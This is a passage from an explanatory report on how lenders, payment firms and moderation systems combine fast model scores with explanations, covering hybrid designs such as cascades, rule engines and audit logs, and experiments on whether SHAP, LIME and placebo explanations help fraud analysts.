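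Even slow explanation methods fit easily within these limits. Abolfadl's slow explainer missed his limit for a live payment, but a single copy running continuously for 30 days could explain about 4.5 million cases. The law therefore rarely requires a lender to produce an explanation before the score goes out. A system can explain the score later, but it has to save the inputs and the model version when it scores. OQ complained to the German regulator in October 2018 and the CJEU ruled in December 2023, by which time the agency might have replaced its model several times.

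Reviewers need a reason sooner, and a lender may want to show one on screen as soon as it refuses an application. But these needs come from how a firm works, and a reason that takes seconds or minutes to produce still meets them.

### What finance professionals put first

Between April and November 2025, Evite and colleagues interviewed 20 people who work with AI in finance about how they weigh explanations against other demands. Most came from European banks, AI suppliers and consultancies. Each participant ranked accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance, cost and speed, then defended the order. The researchers used the rankings to start a discussion and did not analyse them statistically, which was sensible with such a small, hand-picked group.

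Participants generally treated accuracy and compliance as prerequisites. Some ranked compliance low, but only because they took it for granted. One consultant who certifies AI systems said that if a product lacked explanations, "you would just not get the approval". Ease of understanding determined whether colleagues would use a system. Participants ranked speed and cost lower, treating them as limits on what a firm could build.

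How much speed mattered depended on the job. A manager working on systems under development was happy to "press a button in the evening and come in the morning". Another thought nobody would use a tool that took an hour to answer, and an analyst mentioned investigators who must clear financial-crime cases in one to three days. These waits are all far longer than the 200 milliseconds of a card payment, so the interviews are weak evidence about systems that must answer at a checkout, where a late answer can be useless even if it is accurate.

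Two participants from the same bank claimed that the European Central Bank and the European Banking Authority do not allow black-box models, such as neural networks or complex boosted trees, in decision-making. The paper attributes this claim to them and cites no rule to support it. It also describes post-hoc explanations as standard wherever firms use complex models, which would be odd if regulators banned those models. The two participants may have been describing what their own bank could get approved, but a bank that believes in a ban will avoid these models whether or not the ban exists.

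The interviews also show that an explanation that satisfies data scientists may not make sense to their colleagues. One developer built a credit model from unusual data, such as how often customers logged in to the bank's app. The business team didn't understand his charts of SHAP values because they were used to the coefficients of simpler models. He had to sort the inputs by hand into those that steadily raised the score, those that lowered it and those with a more complicated effect. He said the model helped the bank expand its credit-card base by 40%.

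The study is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and it records what people said about their work rather than how their systems performed. The researchers acknowledge that participants may leave out failures and that the way the options were presented may have affected the rankings. The ranking task also makes the five demands seem to compete, although a bank that explains its refusals overnight does not have to choose between explanation and speed.

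### Whether testing outcomes would protect people better

Some critics think the demand for reasons distracts from the more important question of whether the system works. The philosopher Alex John London made this case for medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and no one is yet certain why lithium stabilises mood. Doctors were right to use both drugs, because experience and trials had shown that patients benefited. Theories about how a treatment works have often turned out to be wrong. London concludes that careful testing of accuracy should come before explanation.

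Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam also question the explanations themselves in *The false hope of current approaches to explainability in artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). A heat map on a chest X-ray shows which area influenced the model, but not what the model responded to there. The doctor has to guess, and may assume the model responded to what a good doctor would have noticed. The paper recommends thorough validation, including on data from outside the institution that built the model, and opposes making explanations a condition of clinical use.

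The argument is quite strong for lending. A lender with a limited budget might protect more applicants by finding out that its scores are too high for the self-employed than by sending each applicant a well-written reason. Individual reasons also can't reveal such a pattern. Each one could be accurate even if the model's scores were unfair to a group, and the lender would find the problem only by comparing many decisions.

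Few people would object to an unexplained decision when the stakes are low. Hamilton Mann, in an essay for the Stanford Social Innovation Review, observes that users of autocorrect care whether it works, not why it chose a word. But he advises leaders to put explainability first where a wrong decision could do serious harm, even if performance suffers somewhat. London's argument supports the opposite priority, since patients would most want the more accurate system when the disease is serious.

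The case for relying on outcomes alone is weaker in lending than in medicine. A doctor and a patient usually want the same result. The lender in the earlier example loses £2,700 if it accepts a bad borrower but only £300 of profit if it refuses a good one. A model can therefore serve the lender well while refusing many people who would have repaid, and whoever runs the outcome test chooses which outcome to count.

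A lender also sees what happens to the loans it makes, but not what would have happened to the ones it refuses. It could find some of its mistakes by lending to a random sample of people it would normally turn down. In the example, each such loan to someone who scores 14% would lose £120 on average, so a sample of 100 would cost £12,000. A large lender could afford this, but it would have to keep paying as the model and the economy changed. The sample also wouldn't help a refused applicant outside it, who could still dispute a false entry in her file if she knew that it had affected the decision.

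American law has meanwhile become less demanding about one kind of outcome test. The CFPB will no longer use statistical analysis of disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026). The revised commentary, quoted in Mondaq's *Advocacy Groups And Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule*, still covers neutral criteria that act as proxies for a protected characteristic, but only if someone designed or applied them intending to favour or disadvantage people on that basis. The same article lists SolasAI, whose software helps lenders find bias in credit models, among the plaintiffs. SolasAI has a commercial interest in the result, but its business also shows that lenders can run these tests whether or not they face legal pressure to do so.

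A lender can both test outcomes and give reasons. London's argument succeeds against a firm that offers explanations instead of testing, or that accepts a much less accurate model to get them. It is weaker against a firm that has tested its model and then explains each refusal at little extra cost.

### When the reason and the score disagree

A firm that keeps both a score and a reason may find that they conflict, and a wrong reason can be worse than none. Suppose a lender tells a refused applicant that her credit utilisation was too high, when the score depended on her short credit history. She spends her savings on paying down her cards, which she would not have done if the lender had told her only the score, and the lender refuses her again when she reapplies.

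One of the managers interviewed by Evite and colleagues called an inaccurate explanation "a double issue", because the team must then untangle the explanation's errors as well as the model's. Another participant uses language models to turn Shapley values into ordinary sentences, which adds another chance of error. If the Shapley values identify the right main reason in 90% of cases and the text preserves it in 95% of those, the customer gets the right reason about 86% of the time. A third warned that such text may have little to do with the model's inputs, and he relies on constant manual checks.

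A conflict between the score and the written reason can reveal an error. If a payment gets a low fraud score but the reason mentions that the card was reported stolen, one of them is wrong, and a person should review the payment before the money is sent. Neither would have revealed the problem alone. The firm needs to decide in advance whether the score or the reason controls the decision until that review is finished, or staff may pick the one they prefer.

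A wrong reason that sounds right is a harder problem because it doesn't look like a conflict. Firms can expose some of these reasons by changing the blamed input and rerunning the model, as they can when explainers disagree. This test can mislead when either of two faults would be enough for a refusal, so a careful firm would also change both together. Rudin proposes using a model whose own calculation is the reason, which rules out this kind of disagreement.

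American law requires a lender that refuses credit to give an accurate reason. If the lender can't produce accurate reasons for a model's decisions, it has to change the explanation method or the model. A payment firm has more choice about what to show its fraud analysts. It can keep the score and drop an explanation that fails its tests, particularly if analysts can't tell a wrong reason from a right one.

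## How hybrid systems produce both

A hybrid system can produce a fast score and a reason for it by dividing the work between several programs, so a firm does not need one model that does both. There are five common ways to divide the work, and the choice affects how long customers wait and which of them can get a reason.

### Scoring now and explaining later

In the simplest design, the system scores a payment within milliseconds and saves the inputs and the model's version number. If the customer disputes the decision three weeks later, a program loads the same version, feeds it the saved inputs and runs an explainer. The explainer can be slow because the customer waits only for the score at checkout.

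The copies take up little space. The retailer's fraud model could draw on 111 inputs, which take up less than a kilobyte at 8 bytes each. A firm that handles a million payments a day would need about 325 gigabytes a year to store them.

The copy has to contain the values the model received, such as "four payments in the last hour", as well as the raw payment, because a program that recounted those payments three weeks later might include some that reached the database late. Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, proposes a standard record for automated decisions that includes a hash of the inputs, a short fingerprint that changes if any value changes. The firm also has to keep the inputs themselves, because a hash can show that they are unchanged but can't be used to recover them.

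The firm can test a stored copy by running the model on it again. If the new score differs from the recorded one, any explanation would describe a different calculation from the one that produced the recorded score. The test should also compare the decisions, since Abolfadl's file conversion changed hundreds of decisions while barely changing the scores. The copy should also include the explainer's settings.

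This design is less suitable for language models. A random forest gives the same score every time, but a language model may not write the same reasons twice. If a moderation team asks a model a month later why it removed a post, the model will write a new text that had no influence on the verdict. The team therefore has to save the original text when the model writes it. The rule engine in *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) saves every model answer with the date, the model and the messages that produced it, so it can replay a decision from the saved answers without calling the model again.

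An explanation that arrives later can't prevent a mistake, so this design doesn't help a reviewer with the case open.

### Sending uncertain cases to a slower reasoner

A cascade runs a fast model on every case and passes the uncertain ones to something slower, such as a person or a language model that writes out its reasons. Every case gets a score, but only those passed on get a reasoning trace.

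The retailer's two thresholds leave 14.7% of orders in the review band. Suppose the fast model takes 20 milliseconds and a language model takes another 5 seconds for each order in the band. The mean time per order is

20 ms + 0.147 × 5,000 ms = 755 ms

The median is still 20 milliseconds, because most orders never reach the slow stage. No order takes the mean time of 755 milliseconds. About 85% take 20 milliseconds and the others take just over 5 seconds, so a designer can't predict what customers will experience from either the median or the mean alone.

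The mean is useful for deciding how much hardware to buy. At 100 orders a second, 14.7 orders enter the slow stage every second and stay for 5 seconds, so the system has to handle about 74 of them at once. Widening the review band by one percentage point adds 50 milliseconds to the mean and five orders to the number in progress.

This cascade would take longer than 200 milliseconds for about one payment in seven, but Feedzai's limit allows that for only one in 100,000. A system with that limit has to give an answer before the slow stage finishes. An online retailer can accept an order and finish checking it before shipping the goods, but a bank can't do the same with a cash withdrawal because it can't easily get the money back.

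A cascade also depends on the fast model giving middling scores to the cases it is likely to get wrong. Handschuh and colleagues advise against using a language model's own confidence to decide which cases to pass on. They suggest passing on cases that explicit rules leave undecided, or relying on the model's measured precision on that task. They have not measured this design separately, but the confident mistakes in Apple's moderation study, described earlier, support their warning.

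### The frauds that a cascade never passes on

The retailer's thresholds approve 82,100 of 100,000 orders without review. If 0.5% of those are fraudulent, about 410 fraudulent orders go through. Unless another rule flags them, these orders never reach a reviewer or the slow stage, so they get no written reason, and a better reasoner in the slow stage wouldn't help.

The team can't find the problem by checking the reviewed cases either. Its reviewers and its language model could agree on 99% of the orders in the band, and the team would still know nothing about the orders below it. If the team trained the next fast model only on reviewed orders, that model would have no examples of the frauds the current one missed.

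The remedy is to send a random sample of approved orders through the slow stage as well. A 1% sample of the 82,100 approvals is 821 orders, which would take reviewers about 14 hours at a minute each. On average, the sample would contain about four of the 410 frauds, so the audit would stop very few of them. Its purpose is to estimate how many approved orders are fraudulent.

One sample gives only a rough estimate because it would usually contain between one and eight frauds by chance, which would put the estimated total between 100 and 800. After ten such batches, the team would have found about 41 frauds, usually between 29 and 54, and could estimate the total at roughly 290 to 540 per 100,000 orders. If most of the frauds in the sample had scores just below 500, the team could lower that threshold.

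A team can find more frauds with the same effort by sampling high-scoring approvals more often. Every approval still needs some chance of selection, or the team would learn nothing about the frauds with the lowest scores. The team also has to correct for the unequal chances when it estimates the total number of frauds.

Payment firms learn about many missed frauds when cardholders dispute the charges, though this can take months. A moderation team has no equivalent, so if nobody reports an unsafe post that the fast model passed, only an audit will find it. Wrongly rejected orders are also easy to miss, so the retailer should audit some of the 3,200 it refuses automatically.

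### OpenAI's moderation cascade

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a cascade in large-scale use. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers first pick out relevant content. A slower language model called Safety Reasoner then compares that content with a written policy. The classifiers have high recall, meaning they catch nearly all the relevant content, but they also pass on a lot that turns out to be harmless. In some launches, safety reasoning took up as much as 16% of the computing power.

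These classifiers select texts by subject, while a review band selects cases by uncertainty, but in both systems the second stage cannot catch anything the first stage fails to pass on. If the classifiers flag 95% of unsafe texts and the reasoner recognises 90% of those, the system catches 85.5%, and even a perfect reasoner could not raise that above 95%.

gpt-oss-safeguard is a version of Safety Reasoner that anyone can download, in two sizes. A developer gives it a policy and a text, and it returns a label and its reasoning. Changing the policy means editing a document, whereas an ordinary classifier needs new examples and retraining. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) compares it with other models on three tests. In the first, a text counts as correct only if the model gives the right label under every policy supplied. The other two columns show F1, which combines the share of flagged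 texts that really are violations with the share of violations that the model flags.

| Model | Right under every policy | OpenAI's 2022 moderation data (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the extra training | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

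The scores in the first column look worse than they are, because a model that was right 90% of the time on each of six unrelated policies would score only 53%. Training for the task raised the larger model's score from 32.5% to 46.3%. All these figures are for the reasoning models alone, without the small classifiers in front of them, so they don't measure how much the whole cascade catches.

The slower stage can be less accurate. OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform its language model gpt-oss-safeguard. A team with that many examples might do better to use a classifier for the decision and the language model for new policies or cases that need a written reason.

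OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* shows how developers can trade speed for explanation within the slow stage. They can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high, and ask for a bare 0 or 1, a label with the number of the rule broken, or a label with a short rationale. The guide claims that asking for a rationale makes the model reason more carefully, but gives no measurements. It also warns that adding policies to a single request makes the model slightly less accurate, so a team that checks several policies at once to save time should test how much accuracy it loses.

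OpenAI sometimes runs Safety Reasoner in the background while the user carries on, and intervenes if the model detects something unsafe. The user doesn't have to wait, but may see unsafe material before the check finishes.

### A readable model for the cases it can decide

A third design gives exact reasons to as many people as possible. Every case goes first to a directly interpretable model, such as a short rule list, which decides the cases that its rules cover. A complex model decides the rest. *Gaining Free or Low-Cost Transparency with Interpretable Partial Substitute* (2018) sets out this arrangement, and Wang and Lin (2019), in *Hybrid Predictive Model*, develop it into a method that works with any existing black box. In symbols,

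decision(x) = s(x) if x is in Ω, and c(x) otherwise

Here x is a case, s is the simple model, c is the complex one and Ω is the set of cases that the simple model handles. The system's transparency is the share of cases in Ω, which is 1 for a readable model alone and 0 for a black box alone. Wang and Lin's method searches for a simple model that balances transparency, accuracy and the number of conditions in its rules.

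*Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji, 2023) argues that a hybrid system can sometimes be more accurate than the black box alone. In the paper's example, a complex model can label each of 36 squares on a map yes or no, which allows 2³⁶ possible models, or about 69 billion. If a simpler model takes over the 16 squares in the middle and can only label them in blocks of four, 2²⁴ possibilities remain, or about 17 million. With fewer models to choose from, training is less likely to settle on one that fits the data by luck.

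Their mathematical guarantee assumes that some combination of the two models makes no errors, which real data rarely allow. They find that the best level of transparency falls as the complex model gets more flexible and rises with the amount of data. But they warn against reading exact values from the theory, so a firm has to find the right level by experiment.

HybridCORELS, a program by Ferry and colleagues, extends the CORELS algorithm that produced the rule list for Broward County. A developer can train the complex model first and then look for rules to take over some of its cases, as Wang and Lin do, which suits a firm that already has a model in use. Or the developer can find the rules first, then train the complex model with more weight on the cases they leave over. Earlier methods relied on random searches and often missed the level of transparency the developer wanted. HybridCORELS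 lets the developer set a minimum level and can prove that it has found the best rule list for the chosen settings. Ferry and colleagues report that it performed at least as well as a standalone black box while rules decided some of the cases.

Customers wait hardly any longer than they would for the complex model alone, because checking a short rule list takes almost no time. However, a yes-or-no rule does not produce a graded score. A lender could use the default rate of past borrowers who met a rule as the score for everyone who meets it, but could not rank those people against each other.

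Transparency can also be a misleading measure of who gets a reason. Suppose 10,000 people apply for loans. Rules decide 7,000 of the applications and refuse 200 of them, while the complex model decides 3,000 and refuses 1,800. The system is 70% transparent, but only 200 of the 2,000 people refused can see the exact rule behind the decision. The other 90% need a post-hoc explanation. This is quite likely in practice, because the obviously safe applications are the easiest to decide with simple rules. A lender that chooses this design to help refused customers should measure transparency among refusals.

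### Combining a learned score with explicit rules

Many payment systems run each payment through a learned model and a set of rules in parallel, so the customer waits for whichever takes longer. The model supplies the score and the rules supply a reasoning trace. The two can disagree, so the designer has to decide what happens when they do.

Wielinga and Heyninck (2025), in *Interpretable Hybrid Machine Learning Models Using FOLD-R++ and Answer Set Programming*, combined a machine learning model with rules learned by FOLD-R++. This algorithm learns general rules with exceptions, such as "no heart disease if the scan is normal, unless the patient has this type of chest pain". Their system used the model's prediction when its confidence was above 0.6, and the rules otherwise.

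One study compared a hybrid system with the model alone on five medical datasets, using four kinds of model and repeating each of the 20 combinations on ten random splits of the data. The hybrid was significantly more accurate in six combinations and significantly less accurate in two.

| Dataset and model | Model alone | Rules alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| E. coli proteins, support vector machine | 57.1% | 95.2% | 87.5% |
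| Autism screening, support vector machine | 72.6% | 93.4% | 94.0% |
| Heart disease, support vector machine | 63.5% | 74.3% | 71.3% |
| E. coli proteins, neural network | 92.5% | 95.2% | 94.7% |
| Kidney disease, support vector machine | 91.4% | 62.0% | 93.1% |
| Breast cancer, neural network | 93.6% | 94.4% | 94.4% |
| Autism screening, random forest | 97.4% | 93.4% | 96.1% |
| Breast cancer, random forest | 96.4% | 94.4% | 95.5% |

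The large gains mostly come from adding rules to a poor model. On the autism data, the rules raised the support vector machine (a method that draws a boundary between two groups) to 94.0%, but a random forest reached 97.4% without them. In three of the six improvements, the rules alone beat the hybrid. The kidney data are stronger evidence for the hybrid design, because the rules were right only 62% of the time overall and still improved a model that was right 91.4% of the time.

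The rules never changed a prediction from the fourth kind of model, which takes a vote among the most similar past patients. By default, the software uses five patients, so the winning side always has at least 60% of the vote, which is probably why the model never counted as uncertain. The same threshold of 0.6 can therefore have quite different effects on two models in the same system.

Both significant losses involved random forests that were already very accurate. The researchers attribute the loss on the autism data to rules that overrode correct predictions. They also describe a heart patient whose disease the support vector machine had correctly identified. Because the model's confidence was low, the hybrid applied its rules instead and changed the answer to "absent", which would give such a patient a readable explanation for a wrong diagnosis.

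The rules can also be hard to follow. The main heart-disease rule has seven exceptions, some of which have exceptions of their own. In one case that the paper presents as a correction, the patient met the rule for "absent" and the one exception the paper discusses did not apply, yet the hybrid's answer was "present". One of the other six exceptions may account for this, but the paper's explanation doesn't mention it.

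A hybrid system can also combine the rules and the model by applying whichever outcome is stricter, a method Handschuh and colleagues call a fail-safe union. The designer ranks the possible outcomes by strictness, such as release, hold and block. If the model fails to answer, the system counts its outcome as a hold.

The reported figures for this design come from a hackathon team's test in October 2026, which those who reported them did not rerun. The team built an agent to pay invoices and tested it on 500 artificial ones, 300 of which should not have been paid. The agent paid 178 of the 300 when it used only a small language model to check them, and 89 when it used only ordinary code checks. When it used both and held any invoice that either one flagged, it paid none of the 300. The combined system also held 7 of the 200 legitimate invoices, compared with 2 for the model alone.

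On another set, which the team ran blind before it added some of its checks, the three methods paid 337, 174 and 29 of 600 bad invoices. If the misses of the model and the checks had been unrelated, about 98 bad invoices would have got past both, so the two seem good at catching different frauds. But false alarms also add up. A firm should measure how many good payments it holds each time it adds a check, and it should not use this design where the stricter outcome is dangerous, such as withholding an emergency call.

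### A language model that reads and a rule engine that decides

In the fifth design, a language model extracts facts from a document, and a rule engine alone makes the decision from those facts. This helps with text because a scorecard can't sensibly assign points word by word. For example, the model could label a message as threatening to its reader, and a scorecard could then give that fact 40 points, so the system would have both a score and a trace.

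Handschuh and colleagues describe how to do this with a contract. A rule first calls a model to read the contract. The model returns each fact with a supporting quotation, for example that the customer is Acme AG, with the words "Acme AG (the Customer)". A separate program checks that those exact words appear in the contract. The engine accepts a fact only if its quotation passes this check and contracts can establish that kind of fact. It records a reason for each rejection and treats anything the model didn't report as unknown.

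The check stops the model from inventing quotations, but not from misreading real ones. If the model reported Acme AG as the supplier and quoted the same words, the error would pass the check. The decision could then be wrong even if every later step were logically correct.

The user may wait several seconds for the model to read each document, but the rules take almost no time. If the system reads the documents in advance, later questions are quick and cheap. In a test with 376 documents, reading them once cost 43.6 cents, while a model that worked without rules cost 1.2 cents per question, so reading in advance would become cheaper after about 37 questions.

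The rules helped most with long or exhaustive tasks. At its lowest reasoning effort, the model alone got single decisions right but failed all six questions that asked for a complete list. On the same documents, the hybrid answered all ten test questions correctly. The researchers also simulated intake interviews in which the system asks up to 96 questions and then decides. The hybrid was right in all 770 runs. A reasoning model applying the same rules alone was right in 39 of 60 runs with 64 questions and 31 of 60 with 96, and 45 of its 50 errors were unsafe.

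With up to 48 questions, however, the reasoning model alone was right at least 58 times in 60, not measurably worse than the hybrid. On a simple review of five documents, it was right in all 12 runs, cost less than half as much as the hybrid, and took a third of the time. A firm with a short policy may therefore gain no accuracy from a rule engine, though it might still want one for the trace it produces.

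A weak model can do worse in a hybrid system than alone. One with 8 billion parameters extracted facts correctly 60% of the time alone but only 45% of the time in the hybrid, because it often failed to copy quotations exactly, which led the engine to reject true facts.

A test of telephone triage gives the best evidence that the trace is useful. With 14 simulated callers, the model alone was right in 274 of 280 runs and the hybrid in 243. The hybrid's records showed that all its errors had the same cause, a fault in the component that judged whether a caller had answered a question. After the researchers corrected that component, the hybrid was right in 278 of 280 runs, and in 199 of 200 with new callers, which made it about as accurate as the model alone. A single model that produces its verdict in a single step would have been much harder to repair.

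Most of these tests used artificial cases and one family of models, and the researchers built the rule engine themselves. But they set the designs and criteria for the main studies before running them, and they report the results that were unfavorable to the hybrid.

### What the log has to contain

Solozobov gives an example of a decision that is hard to investigate. A payment scores 0.72, below the review threshold of 0.75, so the system approves it, but it turns out to be fraudulent. The model may have scored the payment too low, or the threshold may have been too high for that kind of payment. An investigator who has only the score can't tell which. The table uses invented details to show what a fuller record might contain.

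| Entry | Example | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The values that the model received, and when | Whether the data about the customer were correct |
| Score | 0.72, from version 14 of the fraud model | Whether that version scores similar payments too low |
| Threshold | 0.75, for domestic payments, since 3 March | Whether the threshold suited this payment |
| Rule path | "Stolen card" checked and not met; "new payee" timed out | Whether a rule failed to run or did not apply |
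| Route | Approved without review; not selected for audit | Why nobody looked at the payment |
| Changes | None | Whether a person or another program altered the result |
| Explanation | None produced | What the customer or reviewer saw |

The log entry for the rule path needs particular care because "no rule fired" could mean that every rule ran and none applied, or that the rule service was down. Handschuh and colleagues keep four results separate for the same reason: a failed call, a reply in the wrong format, a verdict of "unclear" and a fact that remains unknown. Recording all four as "no" would make a broken system look lenient.

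Solozobov argues that hybrids tend to lose evidence between the model and the rules, because different teams often keep the model and rule logs in different formats and for different periods. Suppose a bank keeps its model log for 90 days and its rule log for five years. If a cardholder disputes a payment after 110 days, the bank can still see which rules ran but not the score they used. Using the same case number and retention period for both logs would prevent this.

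One researcher rates types of system by how many of six kinds of evidence they naturally produce. Rule engines produce five, hybrids some and ordinary machine-learning systems very few. The order is plausible, but this is his assessment of his own framework, and he has not measured it on working systems.

Full records cost money, so his scheme allows lighter ones for some decisions. But a firm that keeps light records of automatic approvals would know least about the 410 frauds its cascade missed. The inputs take up less than a kilobyte per payment, so the firm can probably afford to keep them for every case and save money on longer items such as written reasons.

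### Which record governs when score and trace disagree

The governing record in a case's history is the one that determined the outcome. If the system approved a payment because its score of 0.72 was below the 0.75 threshold, the score is the governing record, even if the payment was labeled suspicious in a language model's trace. A score recalculated or a reason written later can show that something went wrong, but it can't replace the original entry.

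For a live case, the firm has to choose in advance which result governs. For payments, it makes sense to choose the stricter one, because a false alarm usually delays the payment by a day, while a missed fraud costs the whole amount. If both kinds of error are serious, a person should decide and should see both records. OpenAI similarly advises developers to state which written policy takes precedence if two conflict.

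A hybrid system should never present a trace from one component as the reason for a decision made by another. In Wielinga and Heyninck's breast-cancer test, a neural network correctly classified a tumour as malignant with a confidence of nearly 1, while the rules classified it as benign. The hybrid kept the correct answer but stored the rules' explanation, which supported the wrong one. Because the neural network's score determined the result, the system needed a post-hoc explanation of the network. A simple fix is to record which component made the decision and show only an explanation of that component.

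A program can catch some contradictions in a language model's answer. If gpt-oss-safeguard labels a post as allowed but cites a rule that the post breaks, the system can send the post to a reviewer. OpenAI warns that the model's reasoning can include policy language that the developer never supplied, so the program should also check that every cited rule is in the developer's policy. Neither check shows that the cited rule produced the verdict, because the model's written reasons can leave out what led to it.

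Conflicts are hardest to find when a program has already removed them. Handschuh and colleagues examined a system in which a language model judged people's answers and a rule engine acted on its verdicts. A function between the two changed some verdicts from "unclear" to "yes" or "no", and recorded "yes" when it could not reach the model. The rule engine received only the function's output, so its trace looked complete and consistent. Handschuh and colleagues recommend writing any such correction as a rule that reads the model's original reply, which keeps both in the log.

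## What fraud analysts did with scores and explanations

Two linked experiments at the online retailer described in the first section tested whether scores and explanations help the people who review payments. The same three professional fraud analysts took part in both. They reviewed real orders from late 2019 that the deployed fraud model had scored, and the researchers already knew which orders were fraudulent.

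### Faster decisions, close to guessing

Jesus and colleagues ran the first experiment in three stages. Analysts saw only the details of each order in the first stage. They also saw the model's score in the second, and a list of six inputs from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter was added in the third. The researchers chose the 1,300 orders so that half were fraudulent, so someone who approved every order would have been right half the time.

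| What the analysts saw | Orders | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Good orders rejected | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Details and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| Details, score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |
| Details, score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |

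With the score, the analysts took 25% less time but did little better than guessing. SHAP seemed to recover most of the lost accuracy while adding about one second per order, but the gain over the score alone was not statistically significant. The paper on the second experiment describes this gain as significant, but the original paper does not. The experiment could easily have missed a real benefit, because the researchers chose a sample size to detect differences of about 15 percentage points and the gain from SHAP was 8.7 points.

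The drop from 62.0% to 51.0% is also uncertain. Its p-value was 0.08, so if the score made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 8% of the time. Jesus and colleagues had set their significance threshold at 10%, but many researchers use 5%.

The analysts missed most of the frauds, whatever information they saw. About 15% of the orders they normally review are fraudulent, so it makes sense to approve most of them. The same habit leads to many mistakes when half the orders are fraudulent.

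### A second experiment, closer to the real job

Amarasinghe and colleagues suspected that the artificial mix of orders had distorted the results. In 2022 they repeated the experiment with the actual fraud rate of 15% and let the analysts escalate orders, as they can at work. They used 500 new orders for each of seven versions of the screen.

Two of the seven versions showed placebo explanations, which look like real ones but contain nothing useful. One listed randomly chosen inputs, and the other listed irrelevant details, such as the seconds in the order's timestamp or the last two digits of the buyer's IP address. If analysts did as well with these as with real explanations, the content of the real ones was not what helped them.

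The researchers also replaced accuracy as the main measure. Accuracy gives a $20 order the same weight as a $2,000 one, and it treats turning away a good customer as equal to sending goods to a thief. Their alternative, percent dollar regret, is the revenue lost through wrong decisions as a percentage of what perfect decisions would have earned:

regret = 100 × [ (β + δλ) × R + a × F ] / [ (1 + λ) × G ]

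G is the total value of the legitimate orders, R is the value of those that the analysts rejected, and F is the value of the frauds that they approved. The other letters are estimates that the researchers based on data and on talks with the analysts:

- λ = 3, because a customer's future purchases are worth about three times the current order.
- β = 0.5, the chance that a rejected customer abandons the purchase instead of paying another way.
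- δ = 0.1, the chance that the customer never comes back.
- a = 3, the loss for each dollar of approved fraud. It covers the refund, the lost goods, card-processing charges and the risk of attracting more fraud.

Rejecting a good order therefore costs 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 times its value, and approving a fraudulent one costs 3 times its value. Suppose an analyst reviews ten $100 orders, two of them fraudulent. Perfect decisions would earn 8 × $100 × 4 = $3,200. An analyst who makes two mistakes has an accuracy of 80%, but the regret depends on which mistakes they are. Approving both frauds loses $600, a regret of 18.8%, while rejecting two good orders loses $160, a regret of 5%.

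With these estimates, an analyst should reject an order when the chance of fraud is above about 21%. If every order had the same value, approving all of them would give a regret of about 13%, which is a baseline for judging the results.

### Two hours for no measurable benefit

The average times below include the ten-minute penalty for each escalated order. Amarasinghe and colleagues assumed that a senior colleague would always decide these orders correctly. The third column subtracts the penalty to estimate how long the analysts themselves spent.

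| What the analysts saw | Average time | Without escalations | Regret | Frauds caught | Good orders rejected | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details only | 79.2 s | 43.8 s | 9.5% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 5.9% |
| Details and score | 51.3 s | 38.1 s | 8.9% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 2.2% |
| With TreeSHAP | 67.3 s | 48.1 s | 9.7% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 3.2% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 65.6 s | 48.8 s | 10.0% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 2.8% |
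| With LIME | 57.7 s | 42.1 s | 11.6% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.6% |
| With random inputs | 56.3 s | 49.1 s | 9.0% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 1.2% |
| With irrelevant details | 62.2 s | 52.6 s | 9.7% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 1.6% |

The score cut the average time by 28 seconds, but about 22 of those came from fewer escalations. The analysts' own work got only about 6 seconds faster, and regret hardly changed.

Compared with the score alone, TreeSHAP explanations slowed the analysts by 16 seconds and TreeInterpreter explanations by 14, both statistically significant differences. None of the explanations significantly improved regret, accuracy or the escalation rate.

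An extra 16 seconds per order adds up to about 2.2 hours over 500 orders. The analysts themselves spent about 1.4 of those hours, and the rest is the time assumed for five more escalations. The retailer's data cover 231,362 orders in eight weeks. If analysts reviewed one in seven of them, TreeSHAP would add about 18 hours of work a week, nearly half of one person's working time.

The explanations may also have led the analysts to miss more frauds. The analysts caught 49% of the frauds with the score alone and about 40% with any of the real explanations. But each version included only about 75 frauds, so the gap is only seven or eight orders and could easily be chance.

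### Placebos and confidence

The placebos led to about the same regret as the real explanations, between 9.0% and 9.7%. So the experiment gives no evidence that the content of the real explanations improved decisions.

TreeSHAP took longer than random inputs and led to more escalations. Amarasinghe and colleagues point out that the analysts saw TreeSHAP first and the placebos last, and may have learned by then to ignore unhelpful explanations. The times without escalations don't fit that suggestion very well. If the analysts had stopped reading the lists, those times should have fallen back towards 38 seconds, but they were 49 seconds with random inputs and 53 with irrelevant details.

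The analysts could tell real explanations from placebos. After each decision, they rated their confidence and the information they had. They were sure of 12% of their decisions with the order details alone and 24% when they also had the score. Real explanations raised this by more than another 10 percentage points, but with placebos it fell back to about the level for the score alone. The analysts also rated the information with placebos as worse than the order details alone, even though it included those details and the score.

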